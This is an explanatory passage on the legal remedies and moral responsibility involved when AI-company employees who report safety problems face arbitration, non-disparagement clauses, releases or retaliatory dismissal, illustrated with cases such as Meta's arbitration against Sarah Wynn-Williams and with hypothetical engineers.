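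Employers argue that arbitration is faster and cheaper than court, which can help an employee who could not afford years of litigation. In California, under *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), a compulsory arbitration agreement must provide a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, a written decision and the same remedies a court could give. The employer must also pay any costs unique to arbitration. California tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court held in 2023 that federal law overrode the ban.

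Some claims can go to court even if the employee agreed to arbitrate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act invalidates advance agreements to arbitrate its retaliation claims and forbids contracts that waive its protections. The Dodd-Frank Act does not bar arbitration of its own retaliation claims, and federal appeals courts have sent some of them to arbitration. A 2022 federal law lets workers take sexual harassment disputes to court, and the eight former SpaceX employees who complained about Elon Musk's posts relied on it. No such exception covers an engineer who sues under section 1102.5 after being fired for reporting a missing safety protocol, so she will probably have to arbitrate if she signed a valid agreement.

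### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A company can also use arbitration to enforce a promise of silence. Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until 2017. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. She signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused senior executives of sexual harassment and of misleading the public about the company's dealings with China. Meta called the book false and out of date.

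Meta went to an emergency arbitrator, who ruled the day after the book was published. He ordered Wynn-Williams, who had not taken part in the hearing, to stop promoting the book, stop disparaging Meta, and withdraw her earlier disparaging remarks as far as she could. He found that Meta would probably succeed in showing a breach of contract. He did not decide whether the book was true, because that makes little difference under a clause like hers.

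The order was temporary, pending a full arbitration, and it did not bind her publisher, which had no such agreement with Meta. The publisher kept selling the book, and the publicity helped make it a bestseller. In April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified about Meta before a US Senate subcommittee. That autumn a British MP told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach of the agreement. Press reports indicated that she had not yet had to pay anything.

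Wynn-Williams could speak to senators but could not promote her book. If she had signed in 2022 or later, the Silenced No More Act would probably have let her describe harassment and other conduct she reasonably believed to be unlawful. It would not have covered the whole memoir, much of which is about conduct by executives that was bad but legal. The Speak Out Act was little use to her because she signed her agreement at the end of the job, not before the dispute.

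Meta had a stronger legal position than OpenAI. It had paid Wynn-Williams severance for her promise, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take something its employees had already earned. Her agreement also didn't depend on undisclosed terms like those OpenAI's employees discovered when they left. Still, OpenAI gave way after a few days of bad publicity, while Meta went ahead despite it and succeeded. An AI employee should therefore not count on a company being unwilling to enforce such a clause.

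### What a release does

A release ends the worker's existing legal claims. If an engineer with a good retaliation claim signs a valid release, a court will normally dismiss the claim without deciding whether the company retaliated.

In exchange for a release of legal claims, the company must give a departing employee something she is not already owed. California employers cannot make an employee sign a release to receive her final wages. A release also generally cannot excuse retaliation that happens after she signs it, so she can still sue if the company later tells other employers not to hire her because of her report.

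A general release can cover claims that the departing employee does not know about. Under section 1542 of California's Civil Code, it does not normally cover claims she did not suspect she had, so most severance agreements include a waiver that names that section. If she signs and later learns from a colleague that her manager had written "get rid of her before she files another report", it will probably be too late to sue over it.

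Sarbanes-Oxley bans waivers, but courts have usually read similar bans in other employment laws to cover only future claims, so such a release may still be valid. Workers can settle existing Sarbanes-Oxley claims, though OSHA must approve the settlement if it is investigating the complaint. A worker can try to cancel a release by proving fraud or duress, but she may have to return the money she received for signing, and feeling that she had little choice is rarely enough to prove duress.

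### The case for these terms

AI companies have secrets that deserve protection. The weights of a leading model can cost billions of dollars to produce but fit on a few hard drives, and an outsider who obtained them could remove the model's safeguards. People who want more disclosure tend to accept this. The Right to Warn letter makes an exception for trade secrets, and Bullock and Arnold warn that a whistleblower law without limits might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors.

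There is also a good case for releases. A company that has just let someone go does not know whether she will sue, and even a weak claim can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to fight, so the company may be willing to pay to remove that risk. The employee gets money soon, does not have to prove anything, and can start her next job without a lawsuit. If the law made releases unenforceable, companies would have much less reason to offer severance, and many employees with no claim would be worse off.

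Defenders make the same argument for non-disparagement clauses. An adult with a lawyer can decide that $60,000 is worth more to her than the right to criticise a former employer, and it seems disrespectful to forbid her to sell that right. She may also want a mutual clause, so that her old manager cannot disparage her to her next employer.

This argument is weaker for non-disparagement clauses than for releases. A release mostly affects the two parties who sign it, but a promise not to criticise a chatbot also affects its users, who did not agree to the promise and received none of the money. Employees at OpenAI also had limited freedom to refuse, because they learned the terms only on leaving and stood to lose equity they had already earned. Trade secrets do not justify the clause either, because a confidentiality agreement already protects them. A non-disparagement clause mainly adds control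 over opinions and over facts that are already public.

### Three months' pay

Suppose Nadia is an engineer at a private AI company in San Francisco. She reports to her manager in writing that the company's chatbot lacks the suicide-prevention protocol that California requires. Five weeks later, the company cuts her position. It offers her three months' pay, $60,000, in exchange for a general release of her legal claims and a promise not to disparage the company.

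| If Nadia signs, she gives up | She keeps |
|---|---|
| Her retaliation and wrongful discharge claims over losing the job | Claims over anything the company does to her later |
| Claims she does not yet know about, if she waives section 1542 | Wages already due, and her right to claim unemployment benefits |
| Any claim to stock she would have earned by staying | Her vested stock, unless her equity plan provides otherwise |
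| Public criticism of the company's lawful conduct, even if it is true | The right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace |
| Money for herself from a discrimination complaint to a federal agency | The right to make such a complaint, to report to other agencies, and to receive an SEC award |
| | The right to testify truthfully when a court or legislature requires it |

Nadia should first work out what her claim is worth. The company acted within 90 days of her report, so California's presumption of retaliation helps her. Suppose her lawyer thinks she has a 30% chance of winning $300,000. The claim is then worth $90,000 on average. If the lawyer takes 40% of any award, her share is worth $54,000, slightly less than the $60,000 offer, and she might wait two years for it. If her chance were 50%, her share would be worth $90,000 and the offer would look low. The company's records could shift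 her chances between 30% and 50%, but she has to decide before she can see them.

Neither figure includes the value of being able to speak. Suppose she signs, and a year later she wants to talk about the chatbot:

- She tells the state Attorney General that the protocol is still missing. The agreement cannot stop her.
- She tells a journalist the same thing. The Silenced No More Act probably protects her, but the company may argue that a missing product feature is not an unlawful act "in the workplace".
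- She tells the journalist that the chatbot makes lonely adults dependent on it, which breaks no law. She has probably broken her promise, and the company could demand damages or its money back.
- She gives the journalist the internal test results. She has also broken the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined, which would have bound her even if she had refused the severance.

Nadia has at least five business days to get advice. If she is 40 or older and the release covers age discrimination, federal law gives her at least 21 days to consider it and seven days after signing to change her mind. She can use the time to negotiate an exception for any statement about safety, in writing, or an end date for the promise. She could also offer to sign only the release, without the promise, for the same $60,000. That would still protect the company from a lawsuit over her dismissal. If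 it refused or offered much less, she would know roughly how much it was paying for her silence.

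## Who is liable, and what a claim can win

Nadia's lawyer valued her claim by supposing that she might win $300,000. If she won, the company would pay, and the manager who chose to cut her position would probably owe her nothing, even if jurors decided he did it out of spite.

### The company and its managers

A company acts through its employees, so it is generally liable for what its managers do in their jobs. It can be liable for a retaliatory firing even if its directors never heard about it and its handbook forbids it. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. Devin Kim sued SpaceX as well as xAI, but SpaceX did not own xAI when xAI fired him, so he will need to show that SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities or shared control over his job.

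California courts have mostly refused to hold managers liable alongside their employers. In *Jones v. The Lodge at Torrey Pines Partnership* (2008), a jury found that a supervisor had retaliated against a hotel employee, and awarded the employee about $1.4 million from the hotel and $155,000 from the supervisor. The California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the supervisor owed nothing. The majority reasoned that supervisors have to make personnel decisions, whereas harassment is avoidable, and that fear of being sued would distort those decisions. The dissenters argued that the statute covers supervisors because it forbids retaliation by any employer "or person".

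*Jones* concerned the state's main discrimination statute. Section 1102.5 uses similar wording to forbid retaliation by an employer "or any person acting on behalf of the employer", but most federal trial judges who have considered it have also refused to hold managers liable. Only the employer can be liable on a *Tameny* claim. This may be why Kim, who blames Jimmy Ba for his firing, sued two companies and not Ba.

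Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee can sue her manager personally, because the Act also forbids retaliation by any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of the company. A court may later dismiss the claim against the manager if she doesn't name him in her first complaint to OSHA. Britain also allows some claims against individuals. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal in London held two directors of an oil company liable, jointly with the company, for about £1.7 million after they arranged the dismissal of a chief executive who had blown the whistle. Personal liability matters most when the company is insolvent, as a failed AI start-up might be.

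A manager who loses such a case might not have to pay personally. California employers must cover losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs, and many companies insure their executives. Criminal penalties are harder to pass on to an employer. Under federal law, retaliating against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal crime is punishable by up to ten years in prison. Violating section 1102.5 is a misdemeanour. Prosecutors rarely bring either charge.

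### When someone else signs the dismissal

At large companies, several people usually take part in a dismissal. A manager complains, human resources investigates, and an executive signs off. If courts considered only the executive's motive, a company could escape liability by having someone who doesn't know the employee approve each firing.

The US Supreme Court largely rejected that defence in *Staub*, the case of the hospital technician who was also an army reservist. California's Court of Appeal had taken a similar view in *Reeves v. Safeway Stores* (2004). Safeway fired a worker who had complained about the sexual harassment of colleagues, and argued that the manager who decided to fire him did not know about the complaints. The court held that this did not protect Safeway if a supervisor who did know had started the process in order to punish him. The UK Supreme Court reached the same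 result in *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019). Kamaljeet Jhuti's line manager responded to her report of rule-breaking by building a false case that she was bad at her job, and the manager who dismissed her believed it in good faith. The court held that the line manager's hidden reason, her report, was the real reason for the dismissal.

Suppose Lena's manager, angry about her email on the skipped biological-risk test, tells the executive that Lena "leaks". If the executive just glances at the file transfer and signs, the manager's motive counts as the company's. If the executive instead reads the access log, hears Lena's explanation and checks what happened to colleagues who broke the same rule, the company has a better defence. But in *Staub*, the court refused to rule that an independent investigation always clears the employer, since the investigator may rely on facts that the biased supervisor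 supplied.

Courts are more reluctant to attribute to the company the motive of an ordinary colleague, who has no authority over anyone's job. A jealous teammate's report of Lena's file transfer does not normally make the company liable unless a manager knew of the motive and used the report anyway.

### What each law offers

| Law | Time to file | Can she sue a manager? | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|
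| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 180 days, to OSHA | Yes | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, distress damages, legal fees |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Three to six years, depending on how a court reads the Act | Disputed | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| Section 1102.5 | Three years | Usually not | Reinstatement, lost pay, distress damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| *Tameny* claim | Two years | No | Lost pay, distress damages, punitive damages |
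| SB 53 (reports of danger) | Probably three years | Probably not | Damages, an injunction, legal fees |
| Title VII | 300 days in California, to a federal or state agency | No | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, and up to $300,000 for distress and punitive damages together |
| New York section 740 | Two years | Unsettled | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages for wilful retaliation |

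The shortest deadline applies to warnings about danger to staff. An employee who relies on the federal workplace safety statute must complain to OSHA within 30 days, as Mondaq's *OSHA Self Audit Programs That Can Lead to Whistleblower Claims* notes. She also depends on the government to take the case further. If OSHA finds retaliation under that statute, the Secretary of Labor may sue, according to J. J. Keller's *Results of the investigation*.

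Negotiating over severance does not normally extend the deadline for filing a claim. If a listed company fires an engineer on 1 June, her Sarbanes-Oxley claim expires on 28 November even if they are still discussing terms, unless the company agrees in writing to extend the time. Employees may eventually have to file such claims elsewhere, because the Labor Department has proposed moving its non-safety whistleblower programmes from OSHA to a civil rights office, according to JD Supra.

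Lawyers usually bring several claims at once because each law has gaps. Bio-Rad, a California laboratory equipment company, fired its top lawyer, Sanford Wadler, after he reported suspected bribery in China. In 2017 a jury awarded him $2.96 million in lost pay, which Dodd-Frank doubled, and $5 million in punitive damages. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out the Dodd-Frank award because he had not reported to the SEC before he was fired. It also threw out the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because of a mistake in the jury instructions. He kept nearly $8 million under his *Tameny* claim alone.

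Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the employer, are hard to win in California. The worker must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. An officer, director or "managing agent" must also have committed or approved the act. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a manager in charge of eight convenience stores was a managing agent because she had substantial discretion over how the stores ran. The leader of a five-person research team probably would not qualify. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages, which can rarely exceed nine times the compensation.

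Judges often award future lost pay instead of reinstating an employee who was unlawfully fired. A safety researcher may not want to return to the manager who removed her, and the company may not trust her with an unreleased model. But for someone with a large grant of unvested stock, reinstatement may be worth more than any other remedy in the table, because the stock starts vesting again.

### Why penalties deter so little

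SB 53's threshold for a large frontier developer is $500 million in annual revenue. The $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5 is 0.002% of that, or about ten and a half minutes' revenue, and it is an even smaller share for the leading AI developers, which earn far more.

SB 53 has a bigger penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. That is still only 0.2% of $500 million. The penalty applies to failures such as not reporting a safety incident or not following a published framework, rather than to retaliation itself, so a covered employee who suffers retaliation has to sue.

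So deterrence depends mostly on private suits, and their expected cost is not much of a deterrent either. Suppose such a company thinks one in ten of the people it fires for reporting violations will sue and win $2 million. Each firing then costs it $200,000 on average, or 0.04% of its annual revenue. If the report would have delayed a launch by a month and cost the company a twelfth of its annual revenue, the delay would have been about 200 times as expensive as the firing.

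This leaves out legal fees, publicity, and the effect on recruits who have other offers. The company could also have to hand over its safety records along with its personnel files. According to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers, retaliation may also influence how regulators judge a company's safety controls. These consequences could easily hurt the company more than the damages would, but an employee who has agreed to arbitration will find most of them harder to bring about.

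### Valuing lost equity

A fired machine-learning engineer can often find another well-paid job within months, so her lost salary may be modest. She may lose more in unvested equity, which she would have earned only by staying. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a company could keep the unvested shares of an employee who resigned, because he had not yet earned them. An employee therefore usually has to claim unvested stock as damages rather than as unpaid wages, by proving that the company fired her unlawfully and that she would otherwise have received the stock.

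Suppose Lena earned $300,000 a year and had $1.5 million of unvested stock, due to vest in three equal yearly parts. She finds a job at the same salary after six months, so she has lost $150,000 in pay. Her new employer also gives her stock worth $250,000 over the rest of the three years.

She might have left before all the stock vested. An expert might estimate a 90% chance that she would still have been there after one year, 80% after two and 70% after three. The three parts are then worth $450,000, $400,000 and $350,000, or $1.2 million in total. Subtracting the new stock leaves $950,000, more than six times her lost salary.

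The figure also depends on when the shares are valued. If the company's shares double before the trial and the court uses the later price, her old stock is worth $2.4 million and her loss rises to $2.15 million. In contract cases, courts have traditionally valued shares at the date of the breach, but the aim in a retaliation case is to put the worker where she would have been without the retaliation. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), an age discrimination case, a federal appeals court let a dismissed executive recover the stock option gains he missed by losing his job. Using a later price can also hurt the worker, because the start-up may fail before the trial.

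A private company's shares have no market price. Lena would point to what investors paid in the latest funding round. The company would prefer the appraisal it obtained for tax purposes, which is usually lower because investors' shares carry rights that employees' shares lack. If employees were able to sell some of their stock at about the right time, the price in that sale is probably the best evidence of what the shares were worth.

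The company will also argue that she should have earned more since. A worker must make reasonable efforts to limit her loss, but she need not take an inferior job. When Twentieth Century-Fox cancelled a musical and offered Shirley MacLaine a western instead, the California Supreme Court held in 1970 that she could refuse it and still collect her fee. A safety researcher could likewise refuse a job in sales. But if she turns down a rival AI company and joins a non-profit at a third of the salary because she no longer wants to build such systems, jurors may decide that part of her loss was her own choice.

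### How complaints to the Labor Department end

California publishes no comparable count of how section 1102.5 and *Tameny* suits end, so the best official figures are federal. As of May 2026, the latest figures on OSHA's data page were still from fiscal year 2023. The table combines OSHA's two categories of settlement.

| Outcome | All statutes, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018 to 2023 |
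|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 23 (0.6%) | 2 (1.8%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 868 (23.8%) | 17 (14.9%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59.0%) | 73 (64.0%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| "Kick-out" | 42 (1.2%) | 12 (10.5%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15.4%) | 10 (8.8%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 114 | 803 |

OSHA upheld only nine complaints in six years, but workers get something more often than that number suggests. A company that expects to lose has a strong reason to settle before OSHA decides, which keeps strong cases out of the top row.

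Kick-outs in the table are almost certainly complaints that workers took to federal court before OSHA decided them. The label appears only under statutes that allow this, and Trevor Murray's case against UBS went to court that way. NBC New York's *OSHA Whistleblower Complaints* instead describes kick-outs as complaints that broke the filing rules, for example by arriving late. But no workplace safety complaint is a kick-out, even though these complaints have the 30-day deadline and make up about three-quarters of the 2023 total. A complaint that leaves OSHA may still succeed or fail later, and the table does not track that outcome.

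OSHA can dismiss a complaint even when the employer did retaliate. It also dismisses complaints if the worker filed late, if the statute did not cover her employer or her report, or if there was too little evidence. An engineer fired for warning about a danger that broke no law would lose under Sarbanes-Oxley, even if she could prove her employer's motive. OSHA's investigators can also miss evidence. *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program*, a 2010 press release from the campaign group PEER, described a report by the Labor Department's inspector general that found 80% of investigations inadequate. Investigators often skipped basic steps such as interviewing witnesses. OSHA may have improved since then.

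A settlement is also weak evidence that the company broke the law. Suppose a company thinks a former employee has a 10% chance of winning $500,000, and that defending the case would cost $300,000. Fighting the claim has an expected cost of $350,000, so the company saves money by settling for $200,000 even though it thinks it has a 90% chance of winning. A worker with an excellent case may accept the same $200,000 because her savings are running out. The amount alone therefore doesn't show how strong a claim was, and most settlements include a statement that the company admits no wrongdoing.

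### What happened to people who spoke up

Official counts cover people who complained to an agency. Researchers have also studied what happened to employees who exposed known scandals.

The best-known study is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. They started with 2,171 US shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against large domestic companies, removed those that judges had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and ended with 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had first brought it to light.

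Employees had exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the named employees, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters they would not do it again.

The 82% is based on what a small group of people alleged, probably no more than about 20. It leaves out those who stayed anonymous, perhaps successfully, and those who kept quiet. The frauds are also only alleged, because the companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing.

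Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud on the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% elsewhere. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, though their data end only two years after it passed. An AI employee could use the False Claims Act if her company lied to win a government contract, but there is no such reward for revealing that a chatbot harms its users.

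A newer study covers more kinds of wrongdoing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Between 17 and 20 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, between 13 and 17 suffered career damage, and four received death threats. The first two figures are ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear.

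Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only whistleblowers who succeeded and became well known. It excludes people who raised a problem quietly and whose manager fixed it within a week, so the true rate of retaliation could be much lower. The rate could also be higher among people whose employers silenced them before anyone noticed. Neither study shows how often AI companies retaliate.

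### Fear of speaking

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers in an October 2026 survey by the firm Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity or vesting.

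The headline refers to safety concerns, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who let a colleague's inflated benchmark score pass would count. The result also depends on whom the agency treated as an AI worker and how it found them, since people with a grievance may be more willing to answer. Fear of retaliation is not evidence that retaliation happens, although it can silence people just as effectively. The two harms people feared, losing equity and being blacklisted, are the ones the law handles worst. Lost equity is hard to value, and an employee who never hears back from other companies will struggle to prove that anyone blacklisted her.

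AIWI may provide better evidence. It has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has promised a report. Respondents do not have to name their employer, which makes honest answers more likely but comparisons between companies impossible.

One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A manager might stop inviting her to early discussions of a new model, or give an interesting project to someone else. Each act may be too small to count as an adverse action, and if she keeps her salary and her stock keeps vesting, she has almost no loss for a court to compensate.

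## What makes a company or manager morally responsible

A manager who stops inviting a critic to meetings may not be legally liable to her, but he may still have treated her badly. How much blame he deserves depends on what his job required, what he knew and what his reasons were. Some or all of the blame may belong to the people above him or to the company.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about a dismissal often use "responsible" in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four of them with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. As *Hart on Responsibility* lists them, they are:

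- Role-responsibility: the duties of a position. The captain is responsible for his passengers' safety, and a head of safety is responsible for making sure that someone reads the test results.
- Causal responsibility: bringing something about. The captain blames the storms for the loss of the ship. Objects and events can be responsible in this sense, but nobody can sensibly blame them.
- Liability-responsibility: being open to punishment or a claim for damages, or, in the moral version, to justified blame.
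- Capacity-responsibility: being able to understand and control one's conduct. If doctors find that the captain is sane, he is responsible in this sense.

Sam Altman wrote that he had not known about OpenAI's exit terms but should have. He admitted failing in his role but denied having the knowledge that would have made him more blameworthy. A company that "takes full responsibility" for a bad dismissal may likewise mean only that it has a duty to fix the mistake.

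### When someone deserves blame

Hart's view of responsibility rests on the idea that people are answerable for what they do if they can understand the considerations that bear on it and can direct their own behaviour. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces this idea back at least to Aristotle. For a particular decision, applying it usually means asking what the person knew and what they could control.

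Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that ignorance excuses an official only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who asks his staff not to tell him why they want someone gone therefore has no excuse. An executive can also be responsible without foreseeing exactly what a subordinate will do. If managers' bonuses depend on the launch date, he should expect some manager to describe a person who delays launches as a poor performer.

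Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me?* that Hart justified blaming people for things that never crossed their minds by their capacity to have done otherwise. On this view, an executive who signs ten dismissals in an afternoon without opening a file can be blamed because he could have opened the files. The case for blaming him is weaker if he read a convincing but forged record, because he could not easily have done better.

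"I had no choice" is rarely true either. As Thompson points out, officials who say this usually mean that they disliked their alternatives. A human resources officer whose boss tells her to draft Ruth's dismissal letter can ask for the reason, object in writing or refuse. If she might lose her own job for refusing, she deserves much less blame than her boss, but probably still some.

Philosophers also distinguish an excuse from a justification. Someone with a justification acted rightly in the circumstances, for example by cutting off a researcher who was about to publish users' private conversations. Someone with an excuse did the wrong thing but deserves little or no blame. If an executive fired Lena because her manager had lied to him, the executive has an excuse, but the company still owes Lena an apology and probably her job.

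### Can a company deserve blame?

In 1979, Peter French made the best-known case for blaming companies themselves. His case relies on a corporation's "internal decision structure", meaning the chart of who decides what and the rules that make a decision count as the company's. If executives dismiss Lena through that structure and in line with company policy, French would say the company dismissed her for its own reasons. If her manager fires her in a temper and the board reverses it the next day, French would attribute the act to the manager alone.

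Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a more cautious version in 2011. On the account that List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, builds on that work, anything is fit for blame if it meets three conditions:

- it can make judgments about right and wrong and act on them;
- it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it;
- it has the freedom and control needed to make those choices.

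List thinks that a well-organised company can meet all three, unlike a crowd of pedestrians. French concluded that corporations also have the rights of moral persons, but List mostly disagrees.

One motive for this view is that people can do great harm together even when none of them does anything very bad. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but the law held nobody responsible in proportion to the harm. List concedes that this does not prove companies can be blameworthy. Perhaps some harms leave a shortfall of blame, as natural disasters do.

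His better argument is that a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. His example is a court with three judges, but the same thing could happen to Lena. Suppose company policy lets a panel fire her only if she broke a rule, the rule was clear, and the breach was serious. The panel votes on each question separately.

| | Broke a rule? | Clear rule? | Serious breach? | Should she go? |
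|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Every condition has a majority, so the policy permits the company to fire Lena, even though all three panel members think it should not. If the company fires her, it seems strange to attribute the judgment behind the firing to any of them. Still, each could have pointed out the absurd result before anyone sent the letter, and any member who noticed it and kept quiet deserves blame for that.

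Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, rejects the idea that a company is an agent separate from its members. He argues that individual members are always causally responsible for what a company does, and that companies have intentions only in an "as if" sense. In the same sense, people say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. This helps them predict its moves, but few would blame the program for what it wants. He also traces the case for corporate agents to a mistake derived from the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A crowd can surround a house although no single person can, but this doesn't make the crowd an agent in addition to the people in it.

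The practical worry behind this is that guilty people will escape blame if the company is blamed instead. Velasquez cites press reports about National Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker that pleaded guilty in 1984 in a scandal over faked tests. According to one headline, two workers had tried to stop the cheating. Blaming only National Semiconductor puts those two workers in the same position as the people who faked the tests.

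Defenders of corporate blame also have trouble explaining how a company can have control over what it does. List and Pettit replied that control is no more mysterious in a group than in a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), that reply is inadequate because it leaves unexplained what a group's control consists of. Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver have since proposed that a company has control if it responds to reasons. Applying their test would mean asking whether a credible warning about a chatbot could change the company's decision to launch it.

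A company that prevents all warnings from reaching its decision-makers may therefore be less fit for blame than one that lets them through. List would address this problem by requiring powerful organisations to show, before they may operate, that they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. One can also blame the people who set the company up this way, and at a young AI company they are often still running it.

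Whether a company is a moral agent matters less for judging a dismissal than the long dispute over it suggests. Thompson notes that society can fine or condemn a company either way, and that individuals feel the consequences in both cases. An employee who opposed the firing may lose money on her shares along with the executive who ordered it. This is a reason to identify the people who made the decision, even when it also makes sense to blame the company.

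### When many people contributed a little

A dismissal usually involves several people, each of whom can blame the others. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Suppose a committee of five, which needs three votes to fire someone, votes four to one to fire Lena. None of the four votes changed the outcome on its own, since the motion would still have passed three to two if any one of the four members had voted against it. If members were responsible only when their own vote changed the outcome, nobody would be responsible for firing her.

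List suggests a better test, under which a member contributed to the result if her vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to produce it. All four members who voted yes contributed, because each one's vote was enough when combined with two of the other three, and those two would not have been enough without it. The member who voted no did not contribute. Thompson makes a related point about the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it clears one person, it clears each of the others too, which cannot be right.

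Not everyone who contributes to a firing is equally to blame. List separates those who carry out a company's decisions, those who authorise them, and those who design the organisation. Lena's firing could involve a security analyst who ran a routine search of her account, a manager who exaggerated what it turned up, an executive who signed without reading, and a founder who had let product managers decide the pay of the people who test their products. The manager probably deserves the most blame for this firing. But if the founder knew about the problem and could have fixed it, he may deserve more blame than the manager for the next five firings.

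Thompson thinks inquiries too often overlook individual responsibility. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided assigning personal blame, partly because its leaders feared that naming culprits would split the commission. He accepts that this was understandable but thinks it had serious drawbacks. A company that reviews an unfair dismissal and finds only "process failures" has made the same choice, which gives the people there little reason to behave differently next time.

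### "She agreed to at-will terms"

Defenders of a dismissal often argue along these lines:

1. The company broke no law when it fired her.
2. She had freely agreed to at-will terms.
3. Nobody wrongs a person by lawfully using a term that she freely agreed to.
4. So the company did not wrong her.

Assuming the company obeyed the law, the strongest defence of the premise about free agreement is *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (Epstein 1984). Richard Epstein, a law professor, treats freedom of contract as part of individual liberty, and doubts that so many workers and employers would keep using at-will terms if only one side gained. He argues that a worker who can quit at any time has some protection against a boss who demands more for the same pay, and that a company can dismiss someone whose poor work is obvious to her colleagues but would be expensive to prove in court. He adds that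 when a company fires people without good reason, its other workers notice and the best of them leave.

Many workers do not know what they have agreed to. In a survey of unemployed workers in St Louis, published in 1997, the law professor Pauline Kim found that about nine in ten wrongly believed it was illegal for an employer to fire someone out of personal dislike. AI researchers may be better informed, and many can choose between employers, so the premise is more plausible for Ruth than for most people.

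Someone can wrong a person by using a power she agreed to, and the argument is weak where it denies this. A novelist may give her editor the final say over her book. If he cuts a chapter because she would not have dinner with him, he has kept to the contract but still wronged her. Giving him the final say did not mean agreeing that he could decide for any reason without criticism.

Epstein himself relies on other workers noticing arbitrary dismissals and thinking worse of the employer, which makes sense only if some lawful dismissals deserve criticism. His article gives good reasons for keeping judges out of most firings, but it does not show that every lawful firing is fair. The market discipline he describes also depends on people finding out what happened, which a non-disparagement clause can prevent.

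The argument is still right that Ruth has no moral claim to keep her job forever, and that the company does not wrong her merely by ending it. Her complaint has to be about why and how the company ended it.

### "They punished her for honest dissent"

Ruth's friends would argue differently:

1. She objected honestly on a matter of public safety.
2. The company fired her for objecting.
3. It is wrong to punish honest dissent on a matter of public safety.
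4. So the company wronged her, whatever the law is.

Much of the support for the third premise comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017). In her preface to EPI's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, she restates her thesis that US law gives employers "sweeping and virtually unaccountable power" over workers, even off duty. Most people would call it an abuse if a mayor punished a resident for warning that a bridge was unsafe, even if a by-law allowed it. The LSE review of her book explains her view that talk of free markets and equal contracts hides the fact that bosses govern too.

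Epstein would answer that a worker can quit, whereas a resident may find it hard to move. Anderson replies, in the words of the American Affairs review, that someone who leaves will find only "competing dictatorships". An engineer who wants to study the most capable models can do so at only a few companies, and managers at those companies may know each other. Anderson's point may therefore apply in AI, even though a well-paid engineer has more bargaining power than a warehouse worker.

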